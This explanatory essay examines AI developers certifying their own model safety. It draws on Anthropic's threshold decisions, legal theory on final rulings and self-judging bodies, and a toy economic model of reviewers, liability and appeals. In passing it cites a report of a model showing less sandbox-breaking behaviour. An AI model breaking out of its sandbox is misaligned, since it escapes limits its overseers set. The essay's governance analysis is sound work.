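# Bodies that judge themselves with final effect, and AI developers that certify their own safety

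## What it means to judge oneself with the last word

A self-judging body is one that decides questions about its own powers, membership, conduct or compliance. Examples include a legislature that settles disputed elections to its own seats, a court that rules on the limits of its own jurisdiction, and a manufacturer that declares its own goods safe. A higher court or a regulator can correct some of these decisions, but others are final, meaning that no other body has the authority to change them. Lawyers and political theorists have argued about such arrangements for centuries. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are a recent example, because they mostly decide for themselves whether a new system is too dangerous to release.

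One such decision came on 22 September 2026, when the American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic had first tested how far the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It distinguishes two levels of danger, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's judgment, had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used on two earlier models. The company had defined CB-2, run the tests and interpreted the results, and its own policy did not require outside approval for the release.

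That policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, is a safety framework, meaning an AI developer's published rules on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer must do when they appear. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons when it can substitute for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

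Developers publish their findings in two main forms. A system card reports on the tests and safeguards of one model and is usually published with it. Cards are long and similar enough for outsiders to study as a genre. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared several companies' cards for transparency and verifiability but did not try to evaluate the models. A risk report periodically assesses the danger from a developer's models and practices taken together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and must explain in it whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes its case on misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their makers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, then lists ways the assessment could be mistaken. It also includes Claude's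 review of the assessment.

### Five powers

The release of Opus 5.5 combined several powers that constitutions and statutes often give to different bodies.

The most obvious part of judging oneself with the last word is writing the rule. Anthropic chose to define CB-2 by the replacement of scarce experts rather than, for example, by any measurable rise in the number of people able to attempt a weapon. It also chose to leave the threshold without numbers. An earlier version of the policy relied on tests specified in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, reasoning that fixed tests may miss new risks or prove too conservative. Anthropic still concedes that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model is far enough away. These reasons are respectable, but a loosely worded rule leaves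 more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

Finding the facts is a separate power from judging them, and the difference is clearer in the next release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announced one underlying model under two names, with stricter safeguards on Fable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes long critical readings of system cards, quotes the results of a biology exercise in which teams worked with the model on research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In a scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Whoever chose the scenarios, the scale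 and the time limit determined much of what there was to judge.

Applying the rule to the facts takes judgment, because the time saved counts towards the threshold, the poor feasibility counts against it, and the figures don't determine how much weight each deserves. Anthropic decided that the model stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, and thinks that most such decisions turn out well, but he objected that readers don't know what higher number would have changed the answer. He was also uneasy about judging each model by its difference from the last. Anthropic had compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, and in July, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it had relied on the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. A developer that reasons this way treats its own earlier rulings as precedents, and after many small steps it can end up far from the case it first examined.

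The same published figures led to opposite verdicts on another threshold. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. According to Mowshowitz's account of the card for Mythos 5.2, the central estimate of the rate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the statistical model gave 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, but called its assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz concluded that a company that cannot rule out a factor of 2 must act as if it has reached it. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, which the rule as written does not settle.

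A day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models and from its overall rate of progress. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the card was about one model and the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It seems that whoever applies a rule may also get to choose when and where to disclose the result.

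A body may also decide the limits of its own authority, a power lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to rule on one's own competence. Anthropic, for example, has promised an outside examination of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted, but insiders decide whether a report meets those conditions. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if the company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of its scaling policy), its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body with a role in the company's governance) judges it so. The Trust can also ask for an outside examination on its own initiative, which makes the arrangement somewhat less circular.

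Finally, a body that judges itself may also amend the rule. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. The July change addressed a case in which AI tools might make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, while the overall pace stayed level or even slowed because other sources of progress were drying up. Anthropic said this would not cross the threshold, explaining that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement and has been hard to define. Such an amendment has the effect of a ruling, because it decides a case before the case arises. It may equally be an honest repair to a badly drafted rule, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which it is. Anthropic does record its amendments in a public changelog. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose them, and the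 board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Few bodies hold all five powers. A criminal jury finds the facts and applies the law to them, but it did not write the law and cannot amend it. A person filling in a tax return does much the same with their own income, but the tax authority can reopen the return. In the United States, by contrast, no court can overturn a jury's acquittal. The acquittal is final, though a final ruling can still be wrong. Even the power to rule on one's own jurisdiction may not be final. An arbitral tribunal, a panel that the parties to a contract appoint in place of a court, usually has this power, but in most countries a court can review its ruling.

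Anthropic held all five powers over CB-2. Within the company, the chief executive and the scaling officer make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination". The law, not the company's policy, determines whether a court or a government could overrule them.

### Audit, review and appeal

Audits, reviews and appeals give outsiders different powers over a decision, but people often use the terms interchangeably. In an audit, an outsider examines the decision and reports findings but cannot change it. In a review, a second body examines the matter again and can change or block the result. An appeal is a review that someone affected by the decision starts. The labels on company documents are a poor guide to the outsider's power, so it is better to ask what happens to the decision if the outsider disagrees.

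By that test, what Anthropic calls "external review" is an audit. The reviewer receives a risk report with few or no redactions and has 30 days to comment in public on the company's reasoning, its conclusions and the redactions in the published version. The reviewer may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, but the company's two officers still make the decision. A review in the proper sense occurs only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic then requires its board and the Trust to approve the report, and either could refuse, but both belong to the company's own governance. As for appeals, staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company must investigate. The policy's governance measures give no comparable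 route to members of the public, who would bear much of the harm from a mistake.

Tests by outsiders before a release are audits too, unless the tester can stop the release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the company Frontier Design and the non-profit evaluator METR all tested the underlying model before Anthropic released it. How much such tests can establish depends on the testers' access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend audits in which third parties with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims. They observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses such information. They propose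 four levels of assurance. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. That body could punish a careless auditor, but this would not give it any power over an AI developer's release. An audit can still matter a great deal without such power, because a customer, an insurer or a legislator may act on the findings. Its effect depends on whether those people read it and have any leverage over the developer.

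Self-certification covers any case in which a producer declares that its product or conduct meets a standard and others accept the declaration in place of an outside decision. In one form, delegated certification, a regulator gives the producer this authority. The American aviation regulator, for example, allows aircraft makers' own staff to approve certain work on its behalf, and it can withdraw the permission. Nobody delegated to Anthropic the authority to decide that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2. The company calls its framework voluntary, although it adds that the framework may serve some regulatory requirements and that it handles other legal duties in separate documents. A government that wanted to make that decision itself would have to create the power to do so, because it has no delegated authority to withdraw.

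Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate. A body that judges itself can therefore believe that someone else should have the last word and still keep it in the meantime.

### Accountability and legitimacy

Accountability and legitimacy are different, though critics who call self-judging bodies unaccountable and illegitimate tend to treat the two complaints as one. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to decide, which philosophers can debate without knowing what people think. In the empirical sense, it is people's acceptance that a body has that right, which researchers can study through surveys and observation.

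A body can have either acceptance or accountability without the other. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the Nobel Prize in Physics, elects its own members, keeps its deliberations on the prize secret for fifty years and hears no appeals, yet physicists and newspapers treat its choice as settled. In 2016, the United States Congress created a board to oversee Puerto Rico's finances. The board must report to the President and Congress every year, and the President can remove its members for cause, but many Puerto Ricans deny that it has any right to decide their budget. It therefore also matters to whom a body is accountable, because the people who can impose consequences may not be the people who live with its decisions.

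Anthropic presents its arrangements for outside examination, staff complaints and briefings to the Trust as measures of accountability. They oblige the company to explain itself, but it is less clear that they satisfy the second half of the definition. An outside examiner can publish a damning verdict, but any penalty has to come from someone else. Roughly once a year, the company also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic specifies that this check does not cover the substance of its decisions, so a company could pass it and still have misjudged a model.

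How much this should worry us depends first on whether bodies that judge themselves make more mistakes than a second body would. That is hard to measure, because someone must know the right answer independently. A recount may reveal it in an election, and a crash may show that an aircraft was unsafe. For CB-2, there may be no such check until better tests exist or somebody misuses a model. Our worry should also depend on whether people accept a ruling less readily when the judge had a stake in it, and whether they are right to. If self-judging does damage in either way, it also matters how much of it an outsider can undo by reviewing the decision, and how much requires the power to overrule it.

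## Whether a final ruling can be wrong

Asking whether self-judging bodies make more mistakes than others assumes that a body with the last word can make mistakes, which some lawyers have doubted. When a supreme court decides what a statute means, everyone has to act on its reading, so it may seem pointless to say that the statute really means something else. If the doubters are right, nobody can fault a final ruling for being inaccurate, and people can only dispute who should have the power to make it. Arguments about that are very old, and they usually begin with the Latin maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own case).

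### The maxim and the last judge

The emperor Justinian's sixth-century Code contains a version of the maxim. The legal scholar Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that the older Theodosian Code seems to have derived it from the rule that people may not testify for themselves.

The leading English precedent is Dr. Bonham's Case of 1610. Thomas Bonham practised medicine in London without a licence from the College of Physicians, whose censors had statutory power to fine and imprison unlicensed practitioners. They fined and later jailed him, and he sued for false imprisonment and won. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the censors were at once judges, ministers and parties, since they passed sentence, carried it out and belonged to a College that kept part of the fines. That share presumably went to the College's treasury rather than to the censors themselves, and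 Coke disliked their power to imprison at least as much, although it earned the College nothing. Even in this classic case, then, the maxim that no one should judge their own cause covered an institution's interests as well as personal greed.

John Locke used the maxim that no one should judge their own case as a reason for having government. In the state of nature, he wrote in his *Second Treatise* (1689), everyone may judge and punish breaches of natural law, but self-love makes people lenient towards themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. Government remedies this with a known law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out the judgment. Locke used the same argument against absolute monarchs, who are only human and judge their own disputes with their subjects. If a ruler and his people disagree about whether he has betrayed their trust, Locke wrote,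 the people shall judge. If the ruler will not accept that, the people can only appeal to heaven, by which Locke meant resistance by force.

Thomas Hobbes had also accepted the maxim, as the seventeenth law of nature in his *Leviathan* (1651), and Bisogni (2015), in *¿Hasta qué punto cuentan los jueces?*, finds the same reasons for it in Hobbes as in Locke. Hobbes added that even if one party were fit to judge the dispute, equity would entitle the other party to judge it as well. But he refused to apply the maxim to the sovereign. He argued that anyone with the authority to judge and punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end, so some judge has to be last. Hobbes still thought the last judge could be wrong. A sovereign could commit what he called iniquity, a breach of natural law, but not injustice, because subjects had authorised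 whatever the sovereign did.

### Hart's scorer

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to show how a ruling can be both final and mistaken. He was answering the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Its supporters could point out that a critic who calls a supreme court's ruling wrong doesn't change anyone's legal rights or duties. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart begins with players who keep score themselves. They have competing interests, but they apply the scoring rule reasonably well and usually agree. A player who states the score is trying to apply the rule to what has happened on the field.

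Now the players appoint an official scorer and agree that the scorer's rulings are final. Those rulings determine the score, whatever the players think. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as possible. A scorer who is drunk, dishonest or inattentive may record a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, and the run counts even though the ruling is wrong. The players could allow appeals, but a fallible person would still have to decide the last one.

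Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer cannot make a mistake, because there is no correct score apart from the one chosen. Players can only guess what the scorer will say, whereas in the ordinary game they can assess the score for themselves, even though their assessments have no official effect. The two games might produce identical scores for a whole afternoon, and a spectator who knew only that the rulings were final could not tell which one was being played.

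The games differ because an ordinary scoring rule has a core of settled meaning. Like any rule, it also has doubtful edges, which Hart calls its open texture, where the scorer must choose. Hart concedes that courts have far more room to choose than scorers, partly because their decisions become precedents. Bisogni thinks Hart did not concede enough and still treated judges too much as people who declare existing law. If Bisogni is right, fewer rulings are clearly right or wrong than Hart supposed, but a final court can still be wrong about any case that falls within the core.

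*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) recounts a similar distinction that Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin drew between meanings of "discretion". A decision may be discretionary because no other official can reverse it, or because the relevant authority has set no standard for it. Dworkin imagined a lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. A sergeant who takes a raw recruit has disobeyed, even if nobody will review his choice. If the order was to pick any five men he liked, taking the recruit might be foolish but would not be disobedient.

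In Brown v. Allen (1953), a case about the power of federal courts to re-examine state criminal convictions, Justice Robert Jackson of the United States Supreme Court wrote that the justices were not final because they were infallible, but "infallible only because we are final". He meant to deflate his own court, though his remark, taken literally, is the confusion that Hart's book set out to remove eight years later. Jackson thought a super-Supreme Court would surely reverse many of his court's reversals, and he denied that a reversal proves that justice has been better done. That denial makes sense only if justice differs from whatever the highest court last decided.

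### Kristan's paradox

Kristan (2016), in *A paradox of Hart's fallible finality*, argues that Hart's position leads to a contradiction. He sets out the reasoning in a short Slovenian essay of the same year, *V kakšnem smislu so dokončne sodne odločbe lahko pravno zmotne*. Suppose that a final judicial decision is legally incorrect, and that it is legally correct to comply with final decisions, as it is in any modern legal system. Then it is legally correct to do what is legally incorrect. Kristan compares this to Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves. Such a barber cannot exist, because he would both shave himself and not shave himself. Perhaps, then, a final decision cannot be legally incorrect.

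Denying that people must comply with final decisions would avoid the paradox, but such a theory would fit only legal systems that have no final decisions. A more promising reply is that the two halves of the paradox concern different acts. Suppose a court of last resort misreads a statute and orders a man to pay a debt he does not owe. The court acted incorrectly in giving the judgment, but the man acts correctly in paying. Kristan considers a version of this reply that assigns one duty to officials and the other to private individuals, and he objects that officials must comply with final decisions too. That is true, but a bailiff who collects the money is still doing something different from the judge who misread the statute, so the reply works if it separates acts instead of people.

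A harder case arises when the court orders something that the law forbids, such as the demolition of a listed building. The duty to obey final decisions then conflicts with the rule that forbids the act. Lawyers resolve such conflicts by asking which rule ranks higher, which is more specific and which is more recent. Kristan argues that the duty to obey has constitutional rank because it follows from the rule of law, so it overrides any ordinary statute. If the other rule is also constitutional, only the courts can settle the conflict, and they do so by a final decision. The decision prevails either way, so he concludes that the law as a whole does not treat it as incorrect.

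A final ruling settles what the owner of the building must do, but the judges may still have failed in their duty when they made it. Hart observes that when a legislature passes a statute to undo a ruling, it concedes that the ruling was valid but not that it was correct. Courts draw the same distinction about their own rulings. In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), the United States Supreme Court wrote that its 1896 decision upholding racial segregation had been wrong the day it was decided, although it had been binding law for decades.

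Kristan (2018), in *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, explains criticism of final rulings differently from Hart. Kristan argues that anyone who gives a judicial decision presents it as agreeing with authoritative legal sources, and that a critic challenges this presupposition rather than proving a legal error. The difference from Hart seems small in practice. To show that a decision does not agree with its sources, a critic has to find something definite in them, which is close to what Hart meant by a core of settled meaning.

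The paradox also applies only to errors about what the law requires. Many self-judging bodies rule on facts as well, and making a ruling final doesn't change the facts. Counting a run doesn't change where the batsman was, and declaring an aircraft safe doesn't make its wings stronger. When Anthropic places a model below CB-2, it is partly making a claim about what the model can do, and that claim may be false no matter who has the final say.

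### How one game becomes the other

A body can move from the ordinary game to scorer's discretion without announcing it. Hart says that players can tolerate occasional bad rulings and still be playing cricket. If bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer repudiates the rule, the players must either stop accepting the rulings or admit that they are playing something else. He holds that a rule binds judges only if they generally comply with it and most people treat departures as wrong, even when nobody can change the result. His account suggests several conditions that make this shift likely, although he does not list them.

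Vague rules make it harder to show that a final ruling is wrong, but vagueness alone does not put a ruling beyond error. In a 1956 essay, Hart described discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, which Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, places between choosing arbitrarily and applying a determinate rule. The problem arises when nobody can describe a case in which the body would have to rule against itself. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons avoids this problem, since a model that plainly did the work of the rare specialists would cross the threshold. Mowshowitz complains that readers cannot tell what higher score would have changed the company's answer. In Hart's terms, he is saying that the rule's core, the set of cases it clearly settles, is too small.

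Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell a careful ruling from a whim. Hart thought that people show they follow a rule largely by how they respond to a challenge, citing the rule in their defence and criticising departures from it, including their own. He admitted that a judge might decide on a hunch and pick a rule afterwards for show. Publishing reasons does not prevent this, but it makes the pretence harder to keep up, because readers can compare the reasons given in different cases.

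A free power to amend rules is dangerous mainly because the body that holds it can choose when to use it. A cricket league can change its scoring rule between seasons and still play much the same game. But a scorer who can change the rule mid-innings, knowing who is batting, never has to record a result he dislikes. Fixed dates for amendments would reduce this danger, as would requiring the body to judge pending cases under the old rule.

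Finally, people can criticize a ruling only if they know the rule and can see what happened. Any spectator at a cricket match can see that the batsman stayed where he was. If only insiders have the test results, departures from the rule may be common, and nobody else will know to treat them as wrong. If an auditor sees those results and publishes a disagreement, the ruling stays in force, but people can still distinguish the correct ruling from the one that was announced.

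### Vermeule's case against the maxim

Vermeule grants that self-judging bodies can be biased, but he denies that this is a sufficient reason to take the decision away from them. American public law lets legislators draw their own districts and lets Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether they are too biased to hear a case. He thinks such arrangements are too numerous, and the exceptions too poorly defined, for the maxim that no one should judge their own case to count even as a presumption. He sees it as at best a reminder that impartiality is one good among several.

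Sometimes no impartial judge is available. Martin v. Hunter's Lessee (1816) concerned whether the United States Supreme Court could overturn state courts' rulings on federal law. Opponents feared that federal judges would become the judges of their own power. Justice Joseph Story replied, much as Hobbes might have, that someone must have the final say, and whoever has it can abuse it. If federal courts did not have it, state courts would be the final judges of their own jurisdiction. Vermeule adds that letting each branch of government interpret the constitution for itself only increases the number of bodies judging themselves.

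In other cases an impartial judge is available but costs too much. At local tennis tournaments, referees often appear only for the last rounds, and until then each player calls the balls that land on their own side. Because both players make calls, each has some reason to be fair in the hope that the other will be too. Vermeule thinks this arrangement is fragile because players make more self-serving calls near the end of a match, when there are fewer chances to retaliate.

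A more impartial decision-maker may also know less about the subject. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), a physician objected to a state medical board that could investigate doctors, have them charged and then decide the charges. The case closely resembles Bonham's case, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. It refused to assume that combining these powers created an unacceptable risk of bias, and it feared that a general ban would invalidate many procedures that worked well in a complex government. Vermeule reads the decision as accepting some risk of bias for the sake of expertise.

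His example for independence is the pay of legislators. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own salaries. But he also opposed letting the states pay them, and Alexander Hamilton warned that those who pay become the masters of those they pay. A fixed sum in the constitution would have avoided both dangers, but delegates thought it would either provoke opposition or become outdated as circumstances changed. They left the matter to Congress. One delegate, Roger Sherman, expected public pressure to make the salaries too low.

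Vermeule uses "energy" to mean a body's readiness to act. Edmund Randolph asked the Convention to exclude treason from the president's power to pardon, because the president might be guilty himself or the traitors might be acting for him. The delegates refused. Hamilton later defended their choice by arguing that a timely pardon can end a rebellion, while a legislature would take too long to assemble. In other cases, Vermeule suggests, self-interest may itself move an official to do something useful.

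Vermeule argues that designers should add precautions against self-dealing until the next one's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. They can often leave the decision with the same body and add a different safeguard, which he calls a substitute protection. For example, a president may pardon traitors, but the pardon power does not cover impeachment, so Congress can still remove him. Each house of Congress may expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which Madison proposed to protect minorities from a hostile majority.

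His examples are persuasive against the view that the maxim has no exceptions, but weaker against the view that anyone who wants to judge themselves should have to justify it. The delegates at Philadelphia treated self-payment in line with the second view, as a danger they needed reasons to accept. Story's argument also proves less than it seems to, because we can admit that some judge must be last and still prefer the one with the smallest stake. Every final court rules on its own authority in some sense, but a court that settles a boundary dispute between two farmers gains nothing from either result.

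Most of Vermeule's examples also include a body that can act if the self-judging goes badly. Voters can remove legislators who overpay themselves, and doctors can usually challenge a medical board in court. These cases support letting a body make the first decision about itself more than the last. The argument from energy has a further weakness, because Vermeule shows only that self-interest *may* coincide with the public good. Elsewhere in the essay, he rejects Madison's theory of checks and balances because it has no mechanism to ensure that rival ambitions produce good results. The same objection applies here, particularly to a company that already has strong commercial reasons to act quickly.

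The most serious difficulty is who weighs these goods against one another. Vermeule addresses the designers of rules and admits that they have to rely on rough judgment under severe uncertainty, which leaves plenty of room for their own interests to influence them. At the Convention in Philadelphia, Benjamin Franklin warned that some of the younger delegates would probably sit in the new Senate, and that if the Convention recommended lucrative posts, people might accuse it of creating them for its own members. The delegates at least had to submit their work to the states for ratification. A company that writes its own safety framework judges its own case before it tests any model, because it decides for itself how much impartiality to give up for expertise or speed.

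## What a second decision adds: models of error and incentive

Vermeule thinks designers must trade impartiality against expertise, independence and speed, but he offers no way to calculate when a second decision-maker is worth having. A small economic model of releasing an AI system can show what that calculation depends on. The model's numbers are hypothetical.

### A developer that bears part of the harm

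Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit B, the same for the developer and for society as a whole, and causes harm H with probability p. The developer bears only a share s of the harm, so its expected loss is spH, while society's is pH. On average, the developer gains from a release whenever p is below B/(sH), but society gains only when p is below B/H.

If B is 10, H is 1,000 and s is 0.2, the developer's cut-off is 5% and society's is 1%. Even a developer that assesses its own system with perfect accuracy will release it if it has a 3% chance of causing the harm, because the developer would pay for only a fifth of the damage.

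The result assumes that the developer and society benefit equally. Customers usually keep part of the benefit, and if the developer collected only 5 of the 10, its cut-off would fall to 2.5%. Competition can have the opposite effect. If an early release also takes business worth 10 from a rival, the developer gains 20 while society still gains 10, and the developer's cut-off rises to 10%.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

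Now suppose there are two kinds of system. Bad ones have a 3% chance of causing the harm, so society loses 20 on average when one is released (an expected harm of 30, less the benefit of 10). Good ones have a 0.5% chance, so society gains 5 on average. Both risks are below the developer's cut-off of 5%, so it releases both kinds. If one system in ten is bad, society gains an average of 2.5 per system. A perfect reviewer would raise that to 4.5 by blocking every bad system and no good ones.

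A real reviewer blocks only a share d of the bad releases and wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones. With d at 0.7 and f at 0.2, society gains 1.4 per system from blocking bad releases (0.1 × 0.7 × 20) and loses 0.9 from blocking good ones (0.9 × 0.2 × 5), so review is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.5 per system. If d is only 0.4, the gain falls to 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 loss, so society would be better off without this reviewer even if the review were free.

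The weaker reviewer is twice as likely to block a bad system as a good one. But good systems are nine times as common, and blocking one does a quarter as much harm as releasing a bad one, so the reviewer would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to block a bad system as a good one for review to benefit society. The table gives society's net gain from review per system, before paying the reviewer, for different shares of bad systems.

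| Share of systems that are bad | Reviewer who catches 70% | Reviewer who catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| 1 in 10 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 in 5 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

Two people can therefore agree about a reviewer's skill but disagree about whether to have one, because one trusts the developer more. They may also disagree about how much society loses from a wrongful block. The calculation counts the whole benefit of a blocked system as lost, but a reviewer may only delay the release while the developer runs more tests. If society lost 4 instead of 5 from a wrongful block, even the weaker reviewer would do slightly more good than harm.

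So far the reviewer has only removed bad systems after the developer submitted them. A penalty for each blocked submission would also change what the developer submits. After paying its share of the harm, the developer expects to gain 4 from releasing a bad system and 9 from releasing a good one. If the reviewer catches 40% of bad systems, a penalty above 6 makes submitting them unprofitable. The developer will keep submitting good systems unless the penalty exceeds 36. Any penalty between 6 and 36 turns the weaker reviewer's net loss of 0.1 into a net gain of 1.1, provided that the developer knows which of its systems are bad.

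An audit has no direct effect in this model, but if customers or courts acted on its findings, the developer would expect to bear a larger share of the harm.

### Making the developer pay

Raising s can achieve the same result without a reviewer. Once the developer bears more than a third of the harm, releasing a bad system is no longer profitable, while releasing a good one remains profitable even if the developer bears all the harm. Society then gets the full 4.5 per system. A reviewer would have no bad systems to catch and could only block good ones by mistake.

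This remedy also works only if the developer knows p. A developer that mistakes a 3% risk for a 0.5% risk will release the system even if it must pay for all the harm. Liability can make a developer care about the danger, and perhaps look harder for it, but a second reviewer may still find what the developer overlooked.

The law also cannot always raise s as far as intended. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists several reasons why firms take too little care even when they are liable. One is judgment-proofness, which means having too few assets to pay for the harm. Suppose our developer is liable for all the harm but owns only 200. If the harm is 1,000, it bears a fifth. If the harm is 10,000, it still loses at most 200, so its cut-off stays at 5% while society's falls to 0.1%. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. A firm that expects a government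 bailout has even less reason to take care.

Insurance can cover losses beyond the developer's own assets, but a developer that can pass losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Insurers can counter this by charging riskier firms more, monitoring them or refusing to cover them. If the law forbade releases without insurance, an insurer's refusal would in effect block the release. Trout favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned jointly by its policyholders). He would exclude pure captives (insurers owned by the single firm they cover), which would let that firm judge itself again. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but says it did not fund the research. He acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide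 information.

### Appeals use what the losers know

A reviewer who examines every system spends most of the time on good ones. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains how courts avoid the equivalent problem. He asks why societies pay for appeal courts instead of better trials, and answers that litigants often know when a court has wronged them. Better trials would cost more in every case, whereas an appeal court hears only the cases that losers bring.

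For this to work, wronged losers must find an appeal worthwhile and other losers must not. Suppose that winning an appeal is worth 100 to the loser and bringing one costs 50. If the appeal court reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 30% of right ones, a wronged loser can expect to get back 80 and will appeal. A loser who deserved to lose can expect only 30 and will not. If appeals cost only 10, both would appeal, and the state could charge a fee so that only the wronged loser does. If appeals cost 100, neither would appeal, and the state could offer a subsidy.

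The same principle can help the weaker reviewer of AI systems. Suppose this reviewer examines only releases that somebody challenges, and people challenge 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reviewer then sees 17 systems in every hundred, and nearly half of them are bad. Review gains 0.64 per system and loses 0.09, for a net gain of 0.55, which is slightly more than the better reviewer achieved by examining everything.

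Edward Schwartz objected in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that rational judges would undo the separation between wronged losers and other losers. A judge who knows that only wronged losers appeal should reverse every appealed decision, but then every loser would appeal. Shavell had assumed that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), he did not find the objection a problem for his model. Confining an appeal court to the trial record can make his assumption more realistic.

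The possibility of appeal can improve decisions even if nobody appeals. Shavell's later paper, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), models a judge who wants something other than the correct result. Suppose the correct award is 100, the judge would like to give the claimant 150, and an appeal costs each side 10. The defendant will appeal against any award above 110, so the judge awards 110 and avoids a reversal. The judge can stray from the correct award only by as much as an appeal costs. If only the claimant could appeal, the judge could safely award the full 150. Shavell mentions the American Social Security Administration, where people can contest a refusal of benefits but there is often no opposing party to contest an overly generous award.

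### The missing appellant

Mistaken safety verdicts are one-sided in the same way. If a reviewer blocks a good system, its developer knows about the decision, understands the evidence and loses a lot of money. If a developer releases a bad system, the people at risk usually don't know that the tests gave cause for doubt, and they may not know that they are at risk. Even if they knew, few would have enough at stake to act. In the example, a bad release causes an expected harm of 30, and if a million people share it equally, nobody would pay much to prevent their share. People can sue after an accident, but that would not undo the release, and some of the victims may be dead.

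If reviewers dislike being overturned, giving only developers a right of appeal would encourage reviewers to approve too much, because developers would appeal wrongful blocks but not wrongful approvals.

Someone else could appeal on behalf of the people at risk, but that person would need the relevant knowledge and a reason to appeal mainly when the verdict is wrong. Employees may know about worrying results, but they could lose their jobs for complaining. A rival company has the money and often the expertise to bring a challenge, but it would want to delay good systems as well as bad ones, so the reviewer would learn little from its challenge. An outside evaluator may have seen the results but signed a contract that limits what it can disclose. The best candidate may be a public advocate, an official with the right to see test results and challenge a release, although the advocate would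 need enough technical staff to understand the results.

Making it easier to complain should help. In Shavell's simplest model, a complete subsidy for appeals leads the judge to make exactly the right decision, because even a small error would provoke an appeal. Paying and protecting whistleblowers at AI developers would serve a similar purpose. But Shavell also shows that when the judge cannot predict who will appeal, some appeals take place, and they may cost more than they are worth.

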